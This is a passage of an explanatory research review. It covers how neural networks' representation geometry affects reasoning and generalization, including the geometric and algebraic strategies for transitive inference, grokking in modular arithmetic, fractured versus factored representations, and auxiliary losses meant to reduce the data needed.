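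In one of their examples, Owen is taller than Zoe, Leo is taller than Max, and Max is taller than Owen. Is Leo taller than Zoe? Someone who knows all four well can compare their heights from memory. This is the geometric strategy, in which learning has already placed the items in order along some direction in the representations. Someone who has never met them has to connect the statements. Leo is taller than Max, who is taller than Owen, who is taller than Zoe, so Leo is taller than Zoe. This is the algebraic strategy, which works on completely new relations.

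Let d be the number of statements that separate two people in the order. Leo and Max are 1 apart, and Leo and Zoe are 3 apart. Under the geometric strategy, a larger distance makes the question easier, because a small error in memory is less likely to reverse the answer. If the error in the remembered difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below x.

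Under the algebraic strategy, a larger distance makes the question harder, because it takes more steps and the reasoner may not finish. Suppose the reasoner has time for K steps and guesses if that isn't enough. If it moves straight from one person towards the other, then

accuracy = ½ + ½ × P(K ≥ d).

The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, with σ equal to 3 and K equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. It covers seven people, so the largest distance is 6.

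| Distance | Geometric accuracy | Algebraic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% |
| 4 | 91% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% |

In the full version of the model, the reasoner may also start in the wrong direction. If it reaches the end of the order without finding the other person, that person must be on the opposite side. This changes the exact figures, but accuracy still falls with distance.

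### The same pattern in networks and people

Russin and colleagues first trained small Transformers on many different orders, with the reasoning steps written out. They then fine-tuned each network on a single order of seven items, showing it only neighbouring pairs. When they asked about these items with no useful information in the prompt, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the order. When the prompt described an order of new items, accuracy fell as distance increased, and the network needed more written steps.

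Forty people did a similar test. Each answered 100 questions about neighbouring pairs to learn the order in which aliens supposedly preferred seven pictures. On later questions about these pictures, their accuracy rose with distance but their response times did not. When the questions were about new pictures and the relations were displayed on the screen, their accuracy fell with distance and their response times increased.

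The researchers also tested open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Some questions were about familiar items, such as which of two countries has more people. Others were about new relations, presented as a list of made-up height comparisons between named people. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar items and fell for the new relations. In 18 of 19 models, the new relations required a longer chain of thought than the familiar items, and the required length grew with distance.

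The language models' results for familiar items are weaker evidence of a geometric strategy than the small networks' results. A language model's training data may have included the fact that China has more people than Iceland, and facts about large differences are probably the easiest to learn. The small networks were trained only on neighbouring pairs of the order they were tested on, so they had to infer the rest. Some earlier studies also found that language models did better at larger distances when the relations were in the prompt, so the reversal may depend on the model and how researchers present the problem.

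### When prior knowledge gets in the way

A prompt can also contradict what a model has learned, for example by stating that trucks are larger than windmills. The geometry then supports a different answer from the prompt. People reason worse in similar cases, when a conclusion conflicts with what they believe, and psychologists call this pattern "content effects".

Russin and colleagues gave their small networks a strong prior by using the same order of items in 20% of the training examples. They then gave the networks prompts that reversed this order. Without written steps, the networks tended to follow the old order, so their answers agreed with the prompt less often than chance. With enough steps, they followed the prompt, but they needed more steps for items further apart in the order.

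Language models showed the same interference, even though they were instructed to use only the comparisons in the prompt. The researchers tested 22 models on five subjects, such as animal weights and the populations of US states, for 110 combinations of model and subject. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was higher in 81 combinations when the prompt agreed with the facts than when it reversed them. A longer chain of thought improved accuracy on the reversed prompts in 98 combinations.

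People were also affected in a second experiment, in which 49 participants read true statements about which animals are heavier and 50 read statements that put the animals in a shuffled order. The second group was less accurate, and its accuracy fell with distance, while the first group's rose. The first group could have answered every question from the statements on the screen, so the rise suggests that they relied at least partly on what they already knew about the animals.

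### Disabling one strategy at a time

These patterns of errors are indirect evidence, so Russin and colleagues also tried to disable the geometric strategy directly. They found the direction in the representations that tracked an item's place in the familiar order and erased it in every layer. The small networks became much worse at answering direct questions about familiar items and no longer favoured the old order when the prompt reversed it, but their accuracy after written reasoning hardly changed.

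To disable the algebraic strategy, the researchers turned off the two attention heads in each network that attended most to the relevant statements during reasoning. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Accuracy after reasoning fell sharply on new or reversed orders, but direct answers about familiar items were unaffected.

The same interventions had similar effects in the language model Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction for state populations reduced its accuracy on direct questions but did not impair its answers after reasoning. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads had roughly the opposite effect. These results are much stronger evidence than the distance effects because they connect each strategy to a separate part of the model, but they cover only one large model and a simple kind of reasoning.

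The two strategies can still compete during learning. When the small networks reasoned in writing while learning a new order, disabling their two context-reading heads improved their later direct answers about non-neighbouring pairs. Reasoning had apparently reduced the need to build a geometry. Russin and colleagues compare this to an earlier experiment in which people who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, later did better on pairs they had not seen. That experiment had only 11 people per drug, so the parallel is tentative.

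### What chain of thought adds

A model could in principle build a geometry from the prompt by ranking all the items before it answers. Russin and colleagues argue that this is usually wasteful for a single question, since the model would have to place every item when it needs only those between the two being compared. They also suggest that a Transformer may be unable to do it in one pass, because it has a fixed number of layers. A chain of thought gets around this limit, since each written step becomes part of the input for the next.

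Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tested a version of the path-star task in which the model reads a new graph in each prompt instead of memorizing one. Models that had to write the path starting from the root did no better than chance at choosing the first node, even on small graphs, but they were perfectly accurate when they wrote it starting from the leaf. Writing backwards turns one difficult inference into a series of easy lookups, each starting from the previous answer. The model can therefore solve this task without a geometric map or more facts if it takes the steps in a convenient order.

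Written steps may also help with questions that involve several different relations. A model can match a leaf to its path by closeness and compare two heights by rank, but neither is enough to find the calling code of the country where a particular painter was born. The model has to find the birthplace, then the country, then the code, and many other places and numbers could lie just as close to the painter. This may be one reason language models have had mixed results on such questions when they answer without a chain of thought.

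Geometry therefore suits inferences about order, closeness or group membership in a domain that stays the same and comes up often. How often it needs to come up depends on how much computation the learning takes. Suppose learning an order takes as much computation as 160 reasoning steps, after which each question about it takes one step, while the algebraic strategy takes three steps per question. The geometric strategy then uses less computation in total after 80 questions about the same order, but never does if every question is about a different order.

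Russin and colleagues found this pattern in the small Transformers. They trained the networks on 100 conflicting orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared, while keeping the amount of training the same. When a few orders dominated, the networks answered well from memory but reasoned poorly about new orders, whereas networks trained on equally common orders reasoned well but remembered poorly. The networks did well at both when the most common order made up between about 61% and 92% of the examples. So with the quantity of data fixed, its variety determined whether a network relied on geometry or on step-by-step reasoning.

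## Can networks trained on the same task generalize differently because of their geometry?

Networks that fit the same examples equally well can generalize differently. Sometimes researchers can compare a single network at different points in training, because it changes long after it has fitted its training data.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

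The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. It answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 updates, but barely generalized to the other half until about 100,000 updates, and took nearly a million to get close to perfect on that half. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as the time taken to generalize divided by the time taken to fit the training data, which is roughly 1,000 here.

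The network's training accuracy was nearly perfect both before and after it generalized, and it received no new data in between. So neither the quantity of data nor the fit to that data explains the difference.

### Addition as rotation

Researchers understand the change best for modular addition. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 goes past the top and ends at 2. A network could memorize each of the 49 sums, or it could place the numbers evenly around a circle and treat addition as rotation. Each number is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, from the next. Adding 5 and 4 means turning 257.1 degrees and then another 205.7, for a total of 462.9 degrees. That is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

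A network can't add angles directly if it stores each number as a point on the circle, but it can use the coordinates of the points. If a and b correspond to the angles α and β, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small Transformers and found that they used this method. The networks used several circles at once, typically three to eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). On a circle with 113 numbers, neighbours are 3.2 degrees apart and easy to confuse. On a circle where each step is 40 times as large, the same neighbours are 127 degrees apart. Combining the circles makes the right answer easier to tell from the wrong ones.

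Since the rotation rule applies to every pair of numbers, a network that has learned it can fill in the rest of the table. Nanda and colleagues found that the network learned the rule gradually. It first memorized the training examples, then built the circular structure while still relying on memory, and finally removed the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped late, well after the circular structure had begun to form.

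Later measurements also suggest that representations improve before accuracy does. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that a measure of representation quality improved steadily throughout training. In *ILDR* (2026), generalization took 4,400 updates for addition, and a geometric signal appeared 400 updates earlier. For division, generalization took 9,100 updates, and the signal appeared 2,900 updates earlier.

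### Why there is a minimum amount of data

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explains how geometry produces generalization and why generalization fails when there is too little data. Its toy network learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network represents each number as a vector, adds the two vectors, and passes the sum to a decoder that outputs the answer.

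Suppose the training data includes 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the vectors satisfy

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈,

the decoder receives exactly the same input for both sums, so it must answer 14 to both. The four vectors form a parallelogram. By counting such parallelograms, the researchers could predict the network's accuracy from the arrangement of its vectors alone. If the vectors are evenly spaced along a line, every possible parallelogram is present and the network gets every sum right.

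Training pushes the vectors towards this arrangement only when the examples require it. Two training examples with the same total supply one equation, three supply two, and so on. Each dimension has ten positions to determine, but shifting or stretching the whole line makes no difference, so the data has to supply eight independent equations.

There are 55 different sums if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as one. A random 40% of them, or 22 examples, covers between 13 and 14 different totals on average, which leaves about 8.5 equations. A random 30% leaves only about 5. This rough count matches the sharp threshold at about 40% that Liu and colleagues found in both their theory and their experiments. Below the threshold, many arrangements fit the training data perfectly, and the data don't determine which one generalizes. Above it, more data also makes the network generalize sooner.

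The threshold varies with the task and the training method. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) found in *When Data Falls Short* that a Transformer trained from scratch on addition or subtraction modulo 113 or 107 did not generalize with 25% of the table or less. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. The time to generalize rises steeply near the threshold. On one task, cutting the data by 1% increased that time by 40–50%. But Power and colleagues allowed each network only 100,000 updates, so some networks that appeared to lack data may just have needed more time.

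Singh and colleagues also got a network to generalize below the threshold. They first trained a teacher network on 35% of the table for arithmetic modulo 113. A student then learned arithmetic modulo 107 from 20% of its table, while also learning to imitate the teacher's output probabilities. The student generalized quickly, whereas a network without a teacher still hadn't generalized after 30,000 updates. The student still needed data, but it needed fewer examples of its own task because it received information that the teacher had learned from a similar one.

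More data doesn't guarantee generalization, either. Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalize on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of the table. A network can fail to learn a rule in the time allowed even when the data is more than sufficient to determine it.

### Does changing the geometry cause the change?

A circle might accompany generalization without causing it, so two studies from 2026 changed the geometry directly while keeping the training data at 30% of the table.

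*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) found that effective dimension always fell before a network generalized. Kazanskii then added a penalty on variance outside the strongest d directions, starting after 2,000 updates for a simple layered network. The best version reduced the time to generalize on modular addition from about 362,000 updates to 6,900, a factor of 52. Transformers generalized only 1.5 to 2 times faster.

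But low dimension alone was not enough for the network to generalize. Without the penalty, the effective dimension of the deepest layer had halved after 15,000–25,000 updates, while generalization took another few hundred thousand. Reducing the representations to eight directions or fewer made learning slower and less reliable, as did applying the penalty too early. The network apparently needs to learn a useful arrangement of its representations before it benefits from discarding the other directions.

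*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) changed a Transformer's architecture so that its internal vectors always had length 1 and could store information only in their directions. This suits modular addition, where the solution consists of angles. The usual network took an average of 54,160 passes through the data to generalize, and the constrained one took 2,480. Part of that gap came from slow training. With a learning rate six times higher, the figures were 7,800 and 820, so the constrained network still generalized more than nine times as fast.

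The same constraint failed on a task with a different structure. The network had to work out the result of doing one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects after another. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The usual network generalized in eight of ten runs, but the constrained one memorized its training data and did not generalize within 100,000 passes. Yildirim concludes that a geometric constraint helps only if it matches the structure of the task. That would make it hard to find one good geometry for language, which combines many kinds of structure.

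Yildirim also removed the delay without constraining the vectors, by making the attention mechanism weigh all tokens equally. This builds in the fact that the order of two added numbers doesn't matter. A constraint on how the network combines its inputs can therefore work as well as one on its geometry. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), a follow-up with 960 training runs, reports that the acceleration depends on how the components interact.

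According to a rival explanation in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), memorizing takes larger weights than the general rule does, and the delay before generalizing is the time weight decay needs to shrink them. Networks learning modular multiplication had larger weights after memorizing than networks learning addition, and their delay was about 3.5 times as long, as the law predicts. But Singh and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay and while the weights were growing, so grokking doesn't always require the weights to shrink.

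The two explanations may also describe the same process. In *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), a simulation that only reduced the size of the weights, while keeping the training loss at exactly zero, produced both delayed generalization and circular representations. Shrinking the weights may therefore be one way that networks form circular representations.

But grokking doesn't always involve a change in representations. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression, which has no hidden representations to change. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic by changing the training conditions. They attribute its dramatic form in arithmetic to representation learning. So delayed generalization is not in itself a sign of geometric change,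 but for modular addition there is good evidence that the arrangement of the numbers determines whether a network generalizes.

Kazanskii and Yildirim measured training time at a fixed quantity of data. They did not test whether a better geometry would have let the networks succeed with fewer examples.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In grokking, accuracy on new examples eventually reveals the poor representation, but Kumar and colleagues worry about cases where it doesn't. Their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that standard training tends to produce two faults. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour also changes the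 trees behind them. The ideal is a "unified factored" representation, in which each concept appears once and can vary without changing the others.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A user saw 15 pictures and picked the most interesting. The program then made new versions by randomly altering the chosen networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users could publish their results for others to continue. Over many generations this produced recognizable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

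Kumar and colleagues tested whether gradient descent would find a similar network for the same picture. The evolved networks had irregular wiring, with connections that skipped layers, and gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull when it started from random weights in that wiring. The researchers therefore converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered one. Where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that passed the value along unchanged, so the converted network performed the same computation. They then gave the same layered architecture random weights and trained it on the picture until its output looked identical.

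The input is only a position, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later neurons built on it. In the trained network, the pictures were a patchwork, and their left and right halves became symmetric only at the final output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, varying one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made it wink. In the apple network, varying a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning, usually breaking the symmetry.

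One possible explanation is that the trained network was well organized, but along combinations of neurons rather than single ones. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the activity along its principal components, which made it look only slightly tidier. They also changed many weights together in random directions, which still altered the evolved skull in meaningful ways but not the trained one. Networks with a more common type of neuron were also disorganized.

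### Objections to the comparison

Each network learned one picture and trained on every pixel, so there were no new inputs to test it on. The experiment therefore doesn't measure generalization in the usual sense, or how many examples either network needed. Varying the weights shows which other pictures are close to the skull in the space of possible networks. This may indicate how easily a network could learn something related, but Kumar and colleagues did not train either network on a second picture.

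Picbreeder's users also supplied a great deal of information that gradient descent never received. At each generation they compared variations and kept the ones they liked, and people tend to like symmetry. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull. Users also had reason to continue from networks whose offspring looked interesting, which favours networks that change in meaningful ways. The two networks therefore differ in history as well as training method, and the Picbreeder network's history includes many pictures and human judgements.

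Kumar and colleagues largely agree that the history matters. They cite an earlier experiment that used the same evolutionary algorithm, without human users, to reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at a target may be a bigger problem than gradient descent.

The evidence from language models is weak. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the total wrong all three times when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. These errors could come from separate mechanisms for the same operation, but they could also have other causes, such as a model's strong tendency to write grammatically, which conflicts with replacing words in a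 sentence. Nobody looked inside the models to check, and GPT-4 no longer made the addition error.

The researchers present their work as a position paper. They do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations, or that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. They accept that a network trained on many skulls instead of one might learn symmetry, perhaps through something like grokking, and that regularization or a different architecture might help. Others have since proposed auxiliary losses to repair fractured representations. The researchers remain concerned about subjects at the edge of human knowledge, where there will never be many examples.

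### Transformers that keep things separate

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, February 2026) gives more reason for optimism. The researchers trained Transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, the five outputs combined into one of 432 tokens. The networks received only these tokens, with no indication that each had five parts.

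To predict the next token, the network has to track how likely each hidden state is. Each process has three states, and since their probabilities add up to 1, two numbers are enough to describe them. Tracking the five processes separately takes

5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

Tracking every combination of states takes

3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

Early in training, the network's representations shrank until about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. Tracking the combinations would have taken 135 dimensions by the same measure. Each process had its own plane, and the planes were almost at right angles to one another. The main network had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have represented all the combinations in full, but larger networks with 480 dimensions also kept the processes separate.

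Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are conditionally independent, meaning that once the network has seen a token, it can update its beliefs about each process without considering the others. Processes can be conditionally independent even when one influences another, and the network still separated them when the researchers linked them in a chain.

Shai and colleagues then broke the condition by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. The network now had to infer whether each token was genuine, which affected its estimates for all five processes at once, so tracking them separately made its predictions worse. The networks still reached about 10 dimensions within a few hundred updates, and only later added more to capture the connections between the processes. When 20% of the tokens were random, the networks stayed close to the separate arrangement throughout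 training. This suggests that the tendency to track processes separately comes from the architecture and training method, not just from the data. Older recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

Shai and colleagues see this as a reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. But the two results are compatible, because the networks were trained on very different data. The hidden processes varied independently over many sequences, so a network that separated them could predict better with fewer dimensions. The skull's mouth and eyes never varied during gradient training, so nothing in the data indicated that they were separate features. Picbreeder's users did see such variation, because they chose among altered versions of each picture.

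The Transformer result is also limited because the networks were small, the data was artificial, and the hidden parts were exact by design. Real subjects rarely divide into such exact parts. The experiments mainly test for entanglement, and do not measure reasoning or the amount of data needed to learn. They also do not show whether a language model uses the same mechanism for arithmetic in physics and accounting.

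### Identical answers from different geometries

If two networks give the same answer to every question, it may seem not to matter how they represent the questions. Braun, Grant and Saxe showed in 2025 that similarity of function and similarity of representation can come apart. A network with two layers and no non-linear functions is enough to see why. It computes

h = W₁x

y = W₂h,

where x is the input, h the representation and y the output. Choose any matrix A that has an inverse, replace W₁ with AW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the output stays the same for every possible input, including ones the network has never seen. But the representation is now Ah, which can have quite different distances and angles. For example, A could leave the vector (1, 0) alone and move (0, 1) to (1, 1), reducing the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees. The reverse is also possible,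 since two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical representations but different outputs.

A difference in geometry is therefore not enough to show that two networks generalize differently. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that networks trained on modular addition can learn different circuits for the same task when the training settings change.

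In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues from a similar ambiguity, without experiments, that training for accurate prediction systematically produces fractured representations. The ambiguity does mean that an accurate network may still have a fractured representation. But training may not usually produce one, since the training method may make some representations more likely than others, as Shai and colleagues found.

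The geometry can still matter once the network has to change. Suppose A shrinks every representation to a tenth of its size, so that the second layer's weights become ten times larger. The outputs stay the same, but a small change to a weight in the first layer now moves the outputs ten times as far, so further training will affect the two networks differently. They may also differ in how well they learn a new category from a few examples, because the prototype rule studied by Sorscher and colleagues depends on the distances between representations. Two networks could be indistinguishable on the task they were trained for and still need different amounts of data for the next one. A good test would be to train both skull networks to draw a second skull from only some of its pixels and compare how many pixels each one needs.

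## Can a better geometry be imposed so that less data is needed?

Researchers can try to improve a network's geometry directly by adding an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that rewards a particular arrangement of the representations. The network then minimizes

total loss = task loss + λ × geometric loss,

where λ sets how much the geometry counts. The data and architecture can stay the same, so any improvement comes from the added objective. But that objective may help for reasons that have little to do with geometry, for example by discouraging overfitting. It also saves data only if the network reaches the same accuracy with fewer examples, and few experiments have tested that.

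### Straightening the path through a text

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) tested this in *Semantic Tube Prediction*. They report that a language model fine-tuned with their auxiliary loss matched ordinary fine-tuning while using one sixteenth of the data.

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that if a language model made no errors, the path of its last-layer vectors through a text would be locally straight, with any short stretch lying close to a line. They borrow the idea from the principle of least action in physics, which determines the path an object takes between two points. On this view, movement along the line is signal and movement to the side is noise, so training should keep the path inside a narrow tube around the line.

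To do this, they pick three random positions in the text, s < r < t, and add the loss

1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s),

where h_s, h_r and h_t are the vectors at those positions. The loss compares the direction of the step from s to r with the direction of the step from r to t. It is 0 if the directions are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For example, if the three vectors are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), the path turns by 45 degrees and the loss is 0.29. The calculation adds almost no cost, because the model computes these vectors anyway.

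Under ordinary fine-tuning, this loss stayed at about 1.4. Three independent random points around a common centre would give about 1.5, so by this measure the vectors hardly formed a path. With λ at 0.08, the loss fell to 0.6, which corresponds to a turn of about 66 degrees. The paths were much straighter but still far from straight. Accuracy was slightly better with λ at 0.02 than at 0.08.

The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on six datasets, covering school mathematics (GSM8K), factual questions (NQ-Open), database queries, everyday situations and two sets of search patterns. They also tried larger Llama models and five other model families on one dataset each, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The tube loss generally gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning.

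The researchers varied the quantity of data on only one dataset, NL-RX-SYNTH, in which the model translates an English description into a regular expression, a pattern that programs use to search text. Halving the data made ordinary fine-tuning much less accurate. With the tube loss, accuracy barely changed with half the data, and with one sixteenth it matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. The trend was similar for the models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers made more passes over the smaller datasets to keep the number of training updates the same, so the method reduced the number of examples needed but not the amount of computation.

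### Does the result violate the scaling law?

Huang and colleagues describe their result as "directly violating the data term of Chinchilla-style scaling laws". If the tube loss reduced the data needed 16-fold at every scale of pretraining, this would be equivalent to dividing the data term, B/D^β, by 16^β, or about 2.8 with the corrected exponent. That would be a large gain, since even a model of unlimited size would reduce the data needed only about 7-fold under the same law.

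But the experiment doesn't test the law, which predicts the loss of a model trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of models that had already learned from an enormous amount of text. They also found that next-token loss, the quantity the law describes, was about the same with and without the tube on the full version of this dataset. Even a large saving in pretraining would show only that the law has different constants for a better method. This would fit Huang and colleagues' own argument that the laws describe typical rather than optimal training.

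The dataset is also narrow. Its listed examples repeatedly combine a few elements, such as vowels, digits and the word "dog". Some of the gain may come from learning an arbitrary notation. Many of the patterns finish with one of two endings that mean the same thing, and the training data uses one 35 times as often as the other. On patterns with the common ending, the model scored 88.5% with the tube loss and 29.9% without it.

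To explain the saving, Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of observations, m, that a model needs to predict a token:

m ≥ (H − ε) / (½ × log(1 + SNR)).

H is the uncertainty about the token at the start, ε is the uncertainty that remains after training, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the representations. Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 doubles the logarithm and so halves the minimum. Reducing the minimum 16-fold would take a ratio of over 65,000 if the ratio started at 1, but only about a 16-fold increase if it started close to zero. The researchers could not measure the ratio and inferred that it had risen from the improvement in accuracy, which makes the explanation partly circular. A lower minimum also doesn't guarantee that a network will need fewer examples in practice.

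### Two outside tests

Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, used the tube loss as a baseline for their own method. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 percentage points on both GSM8K and NQ-Open, and beat the tube loss by about 6 points on GSM8K and 4 on NQ-Open. This implies that the tube loss beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 4 points on GSM8K and 6 on NQ-Open, which is useful support from a separate group.

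They also explain why too much straightening would be harmful. If every vector in a text lay exactly on one line, then

h_t = h_0 + a_t × v,

where v is the direction of the line and a_t is the distance along it. Since h_0 and v are the same throughout the text, the single number a_t would determine all the probabilities for the next token. A model needs far more freedom than that to predict language. Nguyen and colleagues therefore penalize sideways movement only when it exceeds a limit, and enforce even this limit loosely.

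*Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026), a course project, reports a less favourable result from fine-tuning a small mathematics model on 6,132 competition problems. The original model scored 68.8% on GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 73.0%, while fine-tuning with the tube loss lowered it to 66.9%. However, Yuan set λ to 1, and Huang and colleagues usually got their best results between 0.01 and 0.08, so the drop may be the harm that Nguyen and colleagues warn about.

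Yuan's other version applied the loss only at the boundaries between reasoning steps. The path became so regular that extending it in a straight line predicted the next step's vector with 168 times less error than in the original model. Accuracy was 73.0%, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, despite this very large change in geometry. How smooth a path was also did not indicate whether its reasoning was correct.

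The tube loss caused the gains that Huang and colleagues observed, because they changed nothing else. It is less clear that straighter paths were the reason, since a loss that penalized curvature directly worked less well. Huang and colleagues compared their method with other geometric losses, but not with much stronger weight decay, which Kim and colleagues found very effective when a model sees the same data many times. That comparison would help show whether the tube loss improves the geometry in a useful way or mainly prevents overfitting. Both outside tests also used fine-tuning, so neither shows what the tube loss would do in pretraining.

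### Using the theory as a training objective

The tube loss rests on a hypothesis about what good geometry looks like. Shang and colleagues instead trained a network to increase the signal-to-noise ratio, which had accurately predicted how well their networks recognized unfamiliar visual rules.

Their four architectures had developed different geometries under ordinary training. Two were general image networks, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, and two were designed for relational reasoning, the Wild Relation Network and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). Training increased the separation between unfamiliar rules in all four. In the first three, it also raised the effective dimension and reduced the overlap between a rule's variation and the line joining the centres. In SCL, it lowered the dimension and increased the overlap, yet SCL generalized best because its separation grew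 so much. This suggested that SCL might do even better if it kept its separation without losing dimension.

The new objective, SNRloss, adds up

exp(−signal-to-noise ratio)

over all pairs of training rules. A pair with a ratio of 1 contributes 0.37 and a pair with a ratio of 3 contributes 0.05, so training concentrates on the rules that are hardest to tell apart.

SNRloss changed SCL's geometry as intended, raising its effective dimension and reducing overlap. But the error on unfamiliar rules was 16.2%, not significantly different from the error with the standard loss (p = 0.26 across 15 ways of choosing the unfamiliar rules). This may be because, under the formula, a loss of separation can offset a gain in dimension and leave the ratio nearly unchanged. SNRloss beat another geometric method, prototypical loss, which pulls examples of the same rule towards a common centre and had an error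 of 22.7%. Networks trained with prototypical loss had high dimension but the lowest separation.

The formula predicted the errors under all three losses, so it remains a good account of why one network generalizes better than another. But using it as a training objective did not improve on ordinary training, so there was no gain to attribute to the geometry. Shang and colleagues also did not vary the number of training examples, so the experiment cannot show whether SNRloss would help when data is scarce.

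### Rewarding representations that are easy to compress

Both of these methods specify the desired geometry in advance. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead trained a second network, which they called a unified factored organizer (UFO), to recognize regular patterns in the first network. They hoped to correct the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues had described.

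The organizer is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Its input is the activity of the main network, and its reconstruction error is the auxiliary loss. The main network is therefore trained both to do its task and to keep its activity simple enough to compress. The researchers rescale the activity first, so the main network can't lower the loss just by making its activity smaller. They also update the organizer using only the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise the organizer could learn to reconstruct the irregular activity too, and the loss would no longer push the main network to change.

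The researchers first trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder. In successful runs with an organizer, more neurons had symmetrical patterns than under ordinary training. This evidence is weak because the researchers judged the patterns by eye, the results depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

The second task was division modulo 97, the grokking task of Power and colleagues. A two-layer Transformer trained on half of the problems, and the researchers recorded when it reached 99% accuracy on the other half. In the most successful versions, the organizer compressed the network's attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each token. The organizer received either one weight across many problems or all the weights in a layer for one problem. The table gives the median number of updates over eight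 runs, all with weight decay.

| Organizer | One weight, many problems | All weights, one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Random and never trained | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |
| Trained on all activity | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Trained on the most regular activity | 8,000 | 13,000 |

The best organizer made the network generalize about 12 times sooner. Without weight decay, the network generalized 114 times sooner, after 11,000 updates instead of 1,255,000, although two of the eight runs with the organizer never generalized. These figures exclude the extra computation for the organizer. The researchers also chose a weight decay that would make the baseline network generalize reliably after about 100,000 updates, so it was not the fastest baseline available.

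The controls make this the most convincing of the three auxiliary losses. The organizers in each column had the same design and weight in the total loss, and those trained on the most regular activity worked best. But in the second column, even a random organizer cut the time to a third, so some of the benefit comes from restricting the network's activity in almost any way.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from representation geometry. Attention weights determine how a network combines its inputs, but they don't represent those inputs. When the organizer compressed the activity of the hidden neurons instead, the network generalized only two to three times sooner. This fits Yildirim's finding that a constraint on attention alone can remove the delay.

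All the networks trained on half the table, so the organizer saved training time, not data. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the organizer might be most valuable when examples are scarce. They could test this by shrinking the training set until the ordinary network no longer generalizes, then checking whether a network with the organizer still does.

### Learning structure from cellular automata

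Data can also shape a network without teaching it any facts. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on artificial patterns before training them on any text, a stage they call pre-pretraining.

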